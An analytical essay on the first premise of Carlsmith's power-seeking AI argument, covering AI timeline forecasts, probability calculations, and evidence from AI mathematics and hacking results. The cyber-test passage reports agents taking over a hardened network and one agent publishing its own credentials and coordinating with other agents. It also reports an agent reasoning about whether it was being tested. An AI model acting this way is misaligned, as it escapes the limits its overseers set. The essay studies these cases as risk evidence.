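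The group's forecasts first got longer. Its new model, released in December 2025, put the full automation of coding roughly three years later than its previous model had, mainly because the group expected AI to speed up AI research less before then. Other evidence from 2025 also supported longer forecasts. Greenblatt had thought there was a reasonable case for an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress during 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75% as more data came in.

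Forecast dates moved earlier again during 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Based on METR's data, Kokotajlo now thought that time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every 5.5. He also reduced the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one year. This second change was a personal judgement, made because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

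By August the group had become less comfortable relying on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) pointed out that nobody knows what horizon would be enough to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be. They preferred a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and the method estimates how long that gain takes to double. The resulting forecasts were only slightly earlier.

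A much larger change followed in November, after METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR concluded Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though any figure from 1.3 to three times would have been unsurprising. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

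All the forecasters in the group now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development by much. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

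Outsiders can't fully check the evidence behind this change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Not all of the group's simpler calculations depend on METR's estimate, but their dates range from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and several extend recent trends that may not last.

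A broader panel gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before AI solved a series of famous mathematical problems and METR's study of Anthropic.

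Definitions explain much of the disagreement between earlier forecasts, but little of this one. The AI Futures Project's milestone for white-collar work requires AI to be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is at least as demanding as beating the 90th percentile in every non-physical occupation. Yet the group gives AI about an even chance of reaching it before 2028, about two decades before the panel's medians. The group and the panel disagree mainly about how quickly progress in coding and AI research will spread to everything else, and whether AI that improves AI will speed this up. The first premise depends less on these questions, because an APS system only needs to outperform the best humans at some set of powerful tasks.

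### How earlier forecasts did

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Advances those leaders expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months.

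Todd, who writes about AI and had expected faster progress than most forecasters, also underestimated it. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had $100 billion by July.

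Forecasters underestimated AI progress most in mathematics. In an AI Impacts survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Superforecasters had also underestimated progress in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The tournament's AI experts gave 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

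Todd blames two mistakes for the slow forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often predicted a midpoint between the old and new trends. Todd also underrated how quickly benchmark scores rise once they leave the bottom of the scale. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as one from 10% to 20%.

These misses are related, since most involve mathematics, coding or revenue from coding agents. Faster progress than expected in one area, such as reinforcement learning on checkable problems, could have caused several of them. Forecasters did much better on the wider economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on growth or employment by now, and there have been none. The record is therefore good reason to distrust low probabilities for AI that excels at some powerful tasks, including the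 35% or less that seven of Good Judgment's superforecasters gave the first premise in 2022. It is weaker evidence about when AI will replace all human labour.

### Turning a median date into a probability by 2070

A forecaster's median is the date by which they think an event has a 50% chance of happening. The probability they give for 2070 also depends on how widely they spread the remaining 50%. Two forecasters with a median of 2050 could give 2070 probabilities of 95% and 60%.

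Let T be the number of years from the end of 2026 until APS systems become possible and affordable, and let m be its median. If the natural logarithm of T follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, there is about a two-thirds chance that T is between m/2.7 and 2.7m. For a median of 2040, m is 14 years, and the two-thirds range runs from about 2032 to 2065. The long tail on the late side allows for unforeseen obstacles.

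The end of 2070 is 44 years away, so the probability of arrival by then is

P(T ≤ 44) = Φ(ln(44 / m))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. For a median of 2040, ln(44/14) is 1.145, and Φ(1.145) is about 87%. Replacing 44 with 4 gives the probability by the end of 2030.

| Median arrival date (end of year) | Probability by end of 2030 | Probability by end of 2070 |
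|---|---|---|
| 2070 | 1% | 50% |
| 2060 | 2% | 60% |
| 2050 | 4% | 73% |
| 2040 | 11% | 87% |
| 2035 | 21% | 94% |
| 2030 | 50% | 99% |
| 2028 | 76% | 99.9% |

Moving the median forecast from 2070 to 2050 adds 23 percentage points to the probability of arrival by 2070, while moving it from 2035 to 2028 adds less than six, because the probability was already high. The second change therefore has little effect on the first premise, but it cuts the median wait from nine years to two and raises the probability of arrival by 2030 from 21% to 76%. Alignment research that needs eight more years would finish a year before the median arrival date under the 2035 forecast, but six years after it under the 2028 forecast.

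A wider spread makes the probabilities less extreme. If the standard deviation is 1.5 instead of 1, a median of 2030 gives just under 95% by 2070, and a median of 2028 gives 98%.

The calculation also assumes that APS systems arrive eventually. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance that progress stops permanently before then should treat the medians as conditional on arrival and multiply every probability by 0.9. A median of 2050 then gives about 65% by 2070, and a median of 2028 gives about 90%. With a median as early as 2028, most of the remaining doubt about the first premise comes from the chance of a permanent halt, so better forecasts of the arrival date do little to reduce it. A war that permanently destroyed the world's ability to make advanced chips might count as a halt, but a law against building APS systems would not, because the first premise requires only that building them be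 possible and affordable.

None of the forecasts of the past four years used Carlsmith's definition of APS systems, so their medians can't be entered in the table without adjustment. Most of the forecasts require more capability than his definition does, which suggests that the date for the first premise should be earlier than their medians. But they don't explicitly require strategic awareness, which could make the date later.

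### The case for slower progress

The most direct evidence for slower progress comes from comparing benchmarks with real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's figures for how long a task AI can complete inside each company, at 80% reliability, with the METR horizons implied by the same models' general benchmark scores. The implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as either company's figure. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than these forecasts had predicted.

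Some of the gap may come from the comparison itself, because Naam used horizons implied by other benchmarks, and succeeding in a company's daily work is different from passing an automatic test. But a separate test points in the same direction. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave tasks from Epoch AI's own work to six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's overall index of AI capabilities. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

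Critics can also explain why benchmark scores would improve faster than broader abilities. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and it is harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction. METR's November update included some tasks of this harder kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. If the current pace of progress depends on checkable tasks, it may not carry over to the judgement needed to run a research programme or a political campaign.

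The pace may also drop. Companies could increase their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but they can't keep doing so once it makes up a large share. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect growth in training computation and the human research workforce to slow, before counting any help from AI systems that do research.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI will automate most professional work by 2028, but they have much less force against the first premise, because 2070 is so far away. Naam's larger figure for the present gap is a factor of 41. If AI's horizon in real work doubled only once every two years, several times more slowly than METR's measure, it would reach the level that benchmarks imply today after about 5.4 doublings, or 11 years, in 2037. Even if it doubled only once every five years, it would reach that level in about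 2053.

An APS system needs more than the ability to complete long tasks, and a model could learn to complete long programming tasks without ever acquiring good strategic judgement. To show that the first premise is unlikely, a sceptic would have to argue that today's methods can't produce both abilities and that nobody will find better methods in the next 44 years. Poor performance at Epoch AI's office work in 2026 is weak evidence that researchers will fail for that long. The sceptic would also have to explain why the missing judgement matters for every set of powerful tasks, when a computer can check many of the answers in hacking and much scientific research.

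## Whether existing AI systems already meet the first premise

Carlsmith's definition of an APS system has three parts, and a single system must satisfy all of them. One model that proves theorems and another that plans well do not make an APS system unless someone combines them. But a system can have many components, so a language model and the software that lets it act count as one system.

### Mathematics

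On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of them solve the problem fully and another 27% solve special cases. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems that nobody had solved before, and it fully solved roughly 6% of them. The results cover most broad areas of mathematics, and at least three are of the standard that wins a Fields Medal, one of the field's highest honours. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computation.

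Some mathematicians recognised their own methods in the proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. The model used work based on this trick to solve two problems that Sauer considered as far apart as possible, and Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative".

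Matrix multiplication allows a comparison between AI and a whole research community. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers in the obvious way takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 in 1969, and further work had lowered it to about 2.371 by 2024. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier 2026) describes how OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October and in November released a proof that no method can do better, with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. Many researchers had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. Several mathematicians have re-proved the October result, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka 2026) explains the method for other researchers.

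Carlsmith's phrase "outperform the best humans" fits this record well for at least one part of mathematical work. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls the leading systems superhuman at "finding solutions to open mathematical problems". Mathematicians also decide which problems deserve attention and invent the concepts that later work depends on, but the October release did not test those skills.

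Carlsmith also requires that a system can automate the tasks more or less fully. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that a single AI agent produced almost all the results from a single prompt. That is close to full automation of proof-finding, although OpenAI published only ten of the prompts, so outsiders cannot see how much mathematical help the others contained. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November was a collaboration between Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's internal models.

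It is harder to say whether proving theorems gives anyone "significant power in today's world". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but argued that mathematical progress eventually leads to progress in science and technology. The new exponent for matrix multiplication doesn't make today's computers faster, because it describes how the number of steps grows for extremely large matrices and ignores constant factors. Carlsmith's list of powerful tasks includes scientific research, but most of the power gained from research comes from applying it.

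### Hacking

Hacking is also on Carlsmith's list, and it leads to power more directly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can hack simulated company networks. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack that would take people an estimated 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, on a small network with weak defences and a deliberately planted way in.

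AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network with no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, while an older OpenAI model failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive had expected the network to remain unbroken for much longer.

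*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. Zero Energy had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion. The network was small and lacked the cloud services that most organisations use, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

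Even a perfect record on Zero Energy would not show that the models outperform the best human hackers, who might also succeed every time. There is some evidence that the models do not outperform them. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard and none of those rated Elite. If any human experts can solve the Elite challenges, GPT-6 Astra was not yet better than the best people at this kind of work. Its successor may be, since the newer model needed less than half as much time and money on Zero Energy.

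Real attacks are a weaker guide to what the best models can do. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Such attacks provide little evidence about the limits of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off.

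The evidence that AI outperforms the best humans is therefore strongest in mathematics, and the connection to power is clearest in hacking, but neither field provides conclusive evidence for both.

### Agentic planning

Carlsmith distinguishes writing a plan from acting on one. A chatbot that lists ten steps for breaking into a network has only written a plan. On Zero Energy, the models had to act on their plans. AISI gave them one objective, administrative control of the company's research computers, and no instructions for reaching it. They formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different machines and built their own tools.

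Carlsmith counts systems that plan only after someone gives them a task, so it makes no difference that AISI chose the objective. An observer who knew only that objective could have correctly predicted all 12 times that GPT-6.2 Astra would keep working around obstacles until it had control. A sceptic might reply that a language model has no objective and only continues a text as a skilled hacker would, but by Carlsmith's standard this objection matters only if it would lead to different predictions.

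OpenAI uses a similar idea in its safety rules. A model can reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached this level. Of the three parts of the APS definition, current systems most clearly satisfy agentic planning.

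It is less clear whether the model behind the October proofs was planning. Carlsmith counts plans about how a system directs its own reasoning, so hours of work on a proof could qualify. But a finished proof is not enough to tell whether the model found it by planning, just as GPT-3's text was not enough in 2021 to tell whether GPT-3 was planning.

### Strategic awareness

Current language models can sensibly discuss Carlsmith's two test questions, about gaining computing power and resisting being switched off. Their training data includes a great deal about computers, companies and AI safety, and Carlsmith pointed out in 2021 that training on internet text is a poor way to keep a system ignorant of its strategic situation. To meet the premise, though, a system must also use this understanding when it plans.

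Another AISI exercise in 2026 offers some evidence that agents do this. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total on two simulated networks and deliberately left their internet access on. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes an agent that considered whether its surroundings were real. It decided that GitHub, a website where programmers share code, was probably "genuinely real", but apparently still concluded that the developers it was targeting there were part of the test. In a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent published its own GitHub login details so that other agents doing the same test could use them, and later left them instructions on how to coordinate.

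The first agent's reasoning is evidence of situational awareness, though its conclusion about the developers was wrong. The second agent's behaviour is better evidence of strategic awareness, because the agent acted as if access to an account and cooperation with other agents, both small forms of power, would help achieve the objective. Neither case shows how well an agent understands the effects of gaining computing power or avoiding a shutdown, which are Carlsmith's examples.

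A system can have strategic awareness without seeking power. An obedient agent could correctly predict that it would be able to prevent a shutdown and still allow it. A good test would therefore look for harmless uses of the same knowledge. Researchers could give an agent a week-long project, leave a notice among its files that the computer will be switched off on Wednesday, and see whether it saves its work on Tuesday. They could also see whether it plans differently when it can rent extra computing power. If an agent took both facts into account without a reminder, and did so as competently as a human project manager, it would come close to passing Carlsmith's test.

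The evidence for strategic awareness is weaker than the evidence for planning, but it supports the same conclusion. The main dispute is about capability, particularly how many powerful tasks a system must be able to do.

### A weak reading and a strong reading

On a weak reading, the first premise requires only a strategically aware planner that outperforms the best humans at one set of tasks that gives significant power, such as hacking. Carlsmith's wording supports this reading, since he asks only for "some set of tasks" and deliberately set the bar low. GPT-6.2 Astra is a general-purpose model that plans and can take over a well-defended network for $168. OpenAI has already built it, so building it is clearly possible and affordable. It is less certain whether the model is better than the best hackers and has enough strategic awareness. If it falls short, the gap seems small, and developers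 have 44 years to close it. On the weak reading, then, the first premise is arguably true now and almost certain to be true by 2070.

On a strong reading, the premise requires AI that can automate most of the work that gives people and organisations power, including scientific research, business and military strategy, and persuasion. This reading fits the purpose of Carlsmith's definition, which was to pick out systems whose potential to disempower humanity by seeking power is worth taking seriously. It also fits his requirement of near-full automation more closely, since proving a theorem is only a small part of scientific research, which also involves choosing questions, running experiments and judging messy results.

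How Carlsmith arrived at 65% also supports the strong reading. He drew on forecasts of AI that would transform the world or do every task better than people, and he told Aschenbrenner that he was forecasting something more advanced than a human-level language model. A model that excels at hacking but cannot run a research programme is much less capable than the AI in those forecasts.

Nobody has yet shown that AI meets the strong reading. In both mathematics and hacking, a computer can often check whether an attempt has succeeded, and success there is weak evidence that AI could persuade voters or run a military campaign. When Hong gave the leading models tasks from Epoch AI's ordinary work, they also failed to meet its standard for an employee. The weak reading is the more natural way to read Carlsmith's words, but the strong one better matches the danger he was trying to describe.

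### The cost of the weak reading

Readers can interpret the first premise either way, but must then use the same reading for the later premises. On the weak reading, those premises also have to cover futures in which AI never becomes capable of much beyond hacking and other work that a computer can check.

Whether a system excels at one task or many matters most for disempowerment. Carlsmith lists many things that could help an AI system gain power, including hacking, money, computing resources, automated factories, human labour, social influence and new technology. A system that excels only at hacking could steal money and computing power, but it would be much worse at recruiting people, winning political support or developing weapons. It would also have to defeat the cyber defences of its time, which other AI systems might have strengthened.

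The table compares Carlsmith's estimates for the later premises with invented estimates for futures in which only the weak reading comes true by 2070.

| Later premise | Carlsmith's estimates, applied to the strong reading | Invented estimates for futures with weak systems only |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | 80% | 95% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 40% |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
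| Catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| Conditional risk | 7.9% | 0.5% |

The probability for Incentives is higher in the last column because companies have already built such systems. The probabilities for High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment are lower because these systems can do less. Carlsmith told readers to keep weaker systems in mind, so his 7.9% may already average over both kinds of future, in which case the figure for the strong reading alone would be somewhat higher.

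Let s be the probability that the strong reading comes true by 2070, and suppose that the weak reading is certain. Then

overall risk = s × 7.9% + (1 − s) × 0.5%

If s is 80%, the overall risk is 6.3% + 0.1%, or about 6.4%. It is a mistake to multiply the 100% from the weak reading by the 7.9% from the strong one. The result, 7.9%, is too high because it assumes that every future contains AI that can automate research, strategy and persuasion, but in 20% of futures such AI never becomes possible.

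| Probability of the strong reading by 2070 | Correct overall risk | Result of mixing the readings | Overstatement (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2% | 7.9% | 3.7 |
| 65% | 5.3% | 7.9% | 2.6 |
| 80% | 6.4% | 7.9% | 1.5 |
| 95% | 7.5% | 7.9% | 0.4 |

In general, the overstatement is (1 − s) multiplied by the difference between the two conditional risks. It is close to zero when the strong reading is also nearly certain. The distinction therefore matters most to people who are impressed by current AI but doubt that it will spread to all kinds of work.

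Someone might also mix the readings in the opposite direction. They might judge that today's hacking agents have only a 0.5% chance of ever disempowering humanity, then multiply this by 100% for the first premise to get an overall risk of 0.5%. That leaves out the stronger systems that developers may build later. The later premises cover everything up to 2070, not just the systems that first made the first premise true.

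For the same reason, if someone thinks the weak reading is already true, assuming it doesn't change their estimate of the risk. They can't raise Carlsmith's 5% to 8% just by replacing his 65% with 100%, because some of the futures this adds contain only weak systems.

### How the strong reading could still fail by 2070

Carlsmith expected that humans would become able to create agents that rival or exceed their own abilities "absent catastrophe, deliberate choice, or other disruption of scientific progress". The strong reading of the premise could also turn out to be false if the technology itself stops improving.

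A technical plateau would probably begin with work where feedback is slow or expensive. A model can attempt a million programming problems in training, but not a million election campaigns or ten-year drug trials. Carlsmith makes the related point that AI systems trying to improve themselves may need data and trial and error that only the real world can provide. AI might therefore become superhuman at tasks where a computer can check the answer and remain mediocre at others. High costs could also cause a plateau, because the premise requires AI to be affordable as well as possible. But the strong reading fails only if the obstacle lasts until 2070, despite help from AI systems that are already very good at mathematics and programming.

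A war or economic collapse could make the premise false by destroying chip factories, power supplies or the wealth that pays for research, but the damage would have to last. If AI would otherwise meet the strong reading in 2040, a disaster that set research back by 20 years would only move the date to 2060, and the premise would still be true. Copies of models and research papers would probably survive in many places, which would make recovery faster than the original work.

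An enforced halt is harder to classify, because it could make such systems impossible to build or merely leave them unbuilt. Carlsmith describes the first premise as a question of whether "humans learn to create such systems by 2070". If governments permanently stopped the necessary research in 2028, before anyone knew how to automate science and strategy, humans would never learn, and the premise would be false on the strong reading. It would be true on that reading if governments banned the systems in 2040, after several companies had learned how to build them. The ban would then affect Incentives or a later premise, because the risk of prison would give people less reason to build the systems.

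Limits on computing power fall between these cases. Suppose researchers know how to build the systems, but an international agreement keeps every computer too small to train one. The systems would not be financially feasible for a private company, which could not afford to evade the agreement. A large government, however, could leave the agreement and build the computers within a few years. Carlsmith does not say whose budget counts. Since the danger depends on what the most capable actors can do, it seems better to treat these systems as feasible but unbuilt.

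A forecaster should count a halt only once, however they classify it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a halt prevents anyone from building these systems before 2070. Counting it in the first premise multiplies the overall risk by 0.9. Counting it again in Incentives brings the combined multiplier to 0.81, as if the chance of a halt were 19%.

Shorter timelines also leave less time for any of these events to happen first. If a disruption lasting until 2070 had a 1% chance of starting each year, the chance of one starting before AI met the strong reading would be about 13% if that took 14 years and about 4% if it took four. A disruption that starts after AI has met the strong reading can still prevent a catastrophe, but it can't make the first premise false.

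## What a higher first premise does by itself

Suppose it becomes nearly certain that AI able to automate research, strategy and persuasion will be possible by 2070, and nothing else in Carlsmith's argument changes. The probabilities he gives his five later premises multiply to 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 7.9%, which is his conditional risk of catastrophe if the first premise is true. Multiplying this by the probability of the first premise gives the overall risk. Multiplying only the earlier premises' probabilities gives the probability of the milder outcomes that precede catastrophe.

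| First premise | More than $1 trillion of damage | Permanent disempowerment | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 13.5% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 80% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| 95% | 19.8% | 7.9% | 7.5% |
| 99% | 20.6% | 8.2% | 7.8% |
| 100% | 20.8% | 8.3% | 7.9% |

Raising the first premise from 65% to 95% adds 2.4 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and raising it from 95% to 100% adds only 0.4. Because a probability can't exceed 100%, raising this premise alone can multiply Carlsmith's result by at most 1/0.65, or about 1.54.

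A change to one later premise can easily have as large an effect. Raising Disempowerment from 40% to about 62% also multiplies the result by 1.54. Becoming somewhat more pessimistic about recovering from a trillion-dollar AI failure therefore changes the total as much as dropping all of Carlsmith's 2021 doubts about timelines. Carlsmith's central estimate also varied with his mood between 1% and 10%, a range much wider than the full increase of 2.8 points.

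### Who has the most to update

The ceiling differs by forecaster. If p is a forecaster's probability for the first premise and c is their estimate of the risk if that premise is true, their overall risk is p × c, and it rises to c when the premise becomes certain. That multiplies the risk by 1/p, which depends only on how doubtful they were about timelines. The increase in percentage points is (1 − p) × c, which also depends on how dangerous they think APS systems would be.

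| Forecaster | First premise | Product of all premises | Product if the first premise is certain | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 10% | 1.7% | 17% | 10 |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 5.1% | 7.9% | 1.54 |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 44% | 57% | 1.30 |
| Superforecasters' medians, May 2023 | 80% | 0.21% | 0.26% | 1.25 |

Wallace gave no probability for the Catastrophe premise, so his row uses 100%. The table uses products instead of the overall risks that people stated directly, but the factors would be the same for the stated risks. Wallace's 2% would become 20%, and the superforecasters' 1% would become 1.25%.

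The update therefore matters most to people who began with long timelines. One superforecaster put the first premise at 5% and the overall risk at 0.1%. If that forecaster became certain of the first premise and changed nothing else, the risk would rise twentyfold, to 2%. Someone who already put the first premise at 90% could raise their risk estimate by at most a ninth in the same way.

News about timelines can also reverse the order of two people's estimates. Wallace's product rises from a third of Carlsmith's to more than twice Carlsmith's, because Wallace's low figure came almost entirely from doubt that anyone would be able to build APS systems. The gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters does not narrow, as Carlsmith's product goes from about 25 times theirs to about 30 times.

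In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), Carlsmith calculated that the panel's median estimates imply a 0.5% chance of disempowerment by 2070. If the first premise were certain, this would rise to 0.65%, and the chance of a trillion dollars of damage would rise from about 10% to about 13%. For anyone who shares the panel's other views, shorter timelines therefore mainly increase the chance of very expensive accidents.

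### Why a foreseeable rise in worry can be rational

In 2021 Carlsmith gave the first premise a 65% chance of being true, and his numbers implied that learning it was true would raise his risk estimate to 7.9%. His estimate was lower, at 5.1%, because it also accounted for the 35% chance that the premise was false, which would reduce the risk in the argument to zero. The average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.65 × 7.9% + 0.35 × 0% = 5.1%.

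Carlsmith discussed this pattern in a May 2023 essay, using an example from Katja Grace, the first author of the 2017 survey of machine-learning researchers. You are in a boat on a river, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. If there is one, you think there is a 10% chance it is big enough to kill you and a 90% chance it is small enough to survive. Your risk of death is 0.80 × 10%, or 8%.

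You can predict now, with 80% confidence, that a mile later you will have found no sign and your estimate will have risen to 10%, even though you also expect to survive. You shouldn't adopt the 10% in advance, because there is a 20% chance that you will see the sign and your estimate will drop to zero.

The size of a predictable rise is limited. Carlsmith's rule is that nobody should think there is more than a 1/x chance that their probability for something will later grow by a factor of x. Suppose your probability is 5%, and you think there is a 60% chance that it will reach 10%. Even if it falls to zero in every other case, your future estimates will average 6%, so your estimate today should already be at least 6%.

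Updates on the first premise alone always obey this rule. In the boat example, the estimate grows by a factor of 1.25 if no sign is found. The rule allows that growth a probability of at most 1/1.25, or 80%, which is exactly the chance of finding no sign. Carlsmith's estimate grows by a factor of 1.54 with a probability of 65%, which is also the limit. Even a tenfold rise would be reasonable for Wallace, because he gave the discovery that would cause it only a 10% chance. However, a person who gives the first premise 65% and expects their worry to double when APS systems arrive breaks the rule, which allows a doubling a probability of at most 50%. Either their present estimate is too low or the increase they expect is too large.

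In another of Grace's examples, you plan to leave on a long car journey at three o'clock, but the trip has a 10% chance of falling through. If the journey carries a 0.1% risk of an accident, your risk for the day is 0.09% in the morning and rises to 0.1% as you set off. It then falls with every mile you drive safely. Likewise, someone whose risk estimate rises because AI has arrived should expect it to fall again if many years pass without harm, provided that the remaining years are no more dangerous than the earlier ones.

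The boat example assumes that the missing sign isn't evidence about the waterfall's size. If you could hear a loud roar, you would also have learned something about its size, and 10% might no longer be the right probability that the waterfall is big.

### The case for leaving the later premises alone

Carlsmith estimates the probability of each later premise on the assumption that the first is true. To give Alignment Difficulty 40%, he assumed that people can build APS systems and have strong incentives to do so, then judged how hard alignment would be. If all he learns is that people can build APS systems, he has no reason to change the 40%. In the village fair example, learning that rain is certain likewise doesn't change the 75% chance of cancellation given rain.

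Let A stand for the first premise, H for all five later premises together, and E for some new evidence. The argument for leaving the later premises alone requires

P(H | A, E) = P(H | A)

If the evidence (E) changes how likely the first premise (A) is, but not how likely the rest of the argument (H) is when that premise is true, the new overall risk is P(A | E) × P(H | A). In that case, it is correct to replace Carlsmith's 65% and keep his 7.9%.

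The philosopher Richard Jeffrey calls this condition rigidity in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983). He studied how people should revise their probabilities when evidence makes them more confident of something without making them certain. In his example, you are about to hear a recording of Shakespeare, and you know the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. You think the two are about equally likely. When the recording starts, the voice sounds like Gielgud's, and your probability that he is the reader rises to 90%.

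You also think the reader is likely to have loved the actress Vivien Leigh if he is Olivier, and unlikely to if he is Gielgud. Jeffrey gives no numbers for this, so suppose the probabilities are 90% and 10%. Before you hear the voice, the chance that the reader loved Leigh is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10%, or 50%. Afterwards it is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10%, or 18%. It fell only because you now think the reader is probably Gielgud. You learned nothing new from the voice about either man's feelings, so rigidity holds.

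Suppose the recording opens with the reader, who sounds like Gielgud, dedicating the performance to Leigh, "the love of my life". You may still be 90% sure that the reader is Gielgud, but you can't keep giving only a 10% chance that Gielgud loved Leigh. The recording has changed both the probability that the reader is Gielgud and the probability that he loved Leigh if he is Gielgud, so rigidity fails. If you kept the old 10%, you would give only an 18% chance that the reader loved Leigh, even though he has just said so.

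According to Jeffrey, updating with the old conditional probabilities is correct exactly when rigidity holds. Carlsmith's wording can't guarantee that it holds. His later premises are conditional on A, the bare fact that APS systems are possible, whereas people who follow AI learn E, which also covers what methods worked, how quickly, and how the resulting systems behave. In the village fair example, this is the difference between learning that it will rain and learning that a storm will start at dawn.

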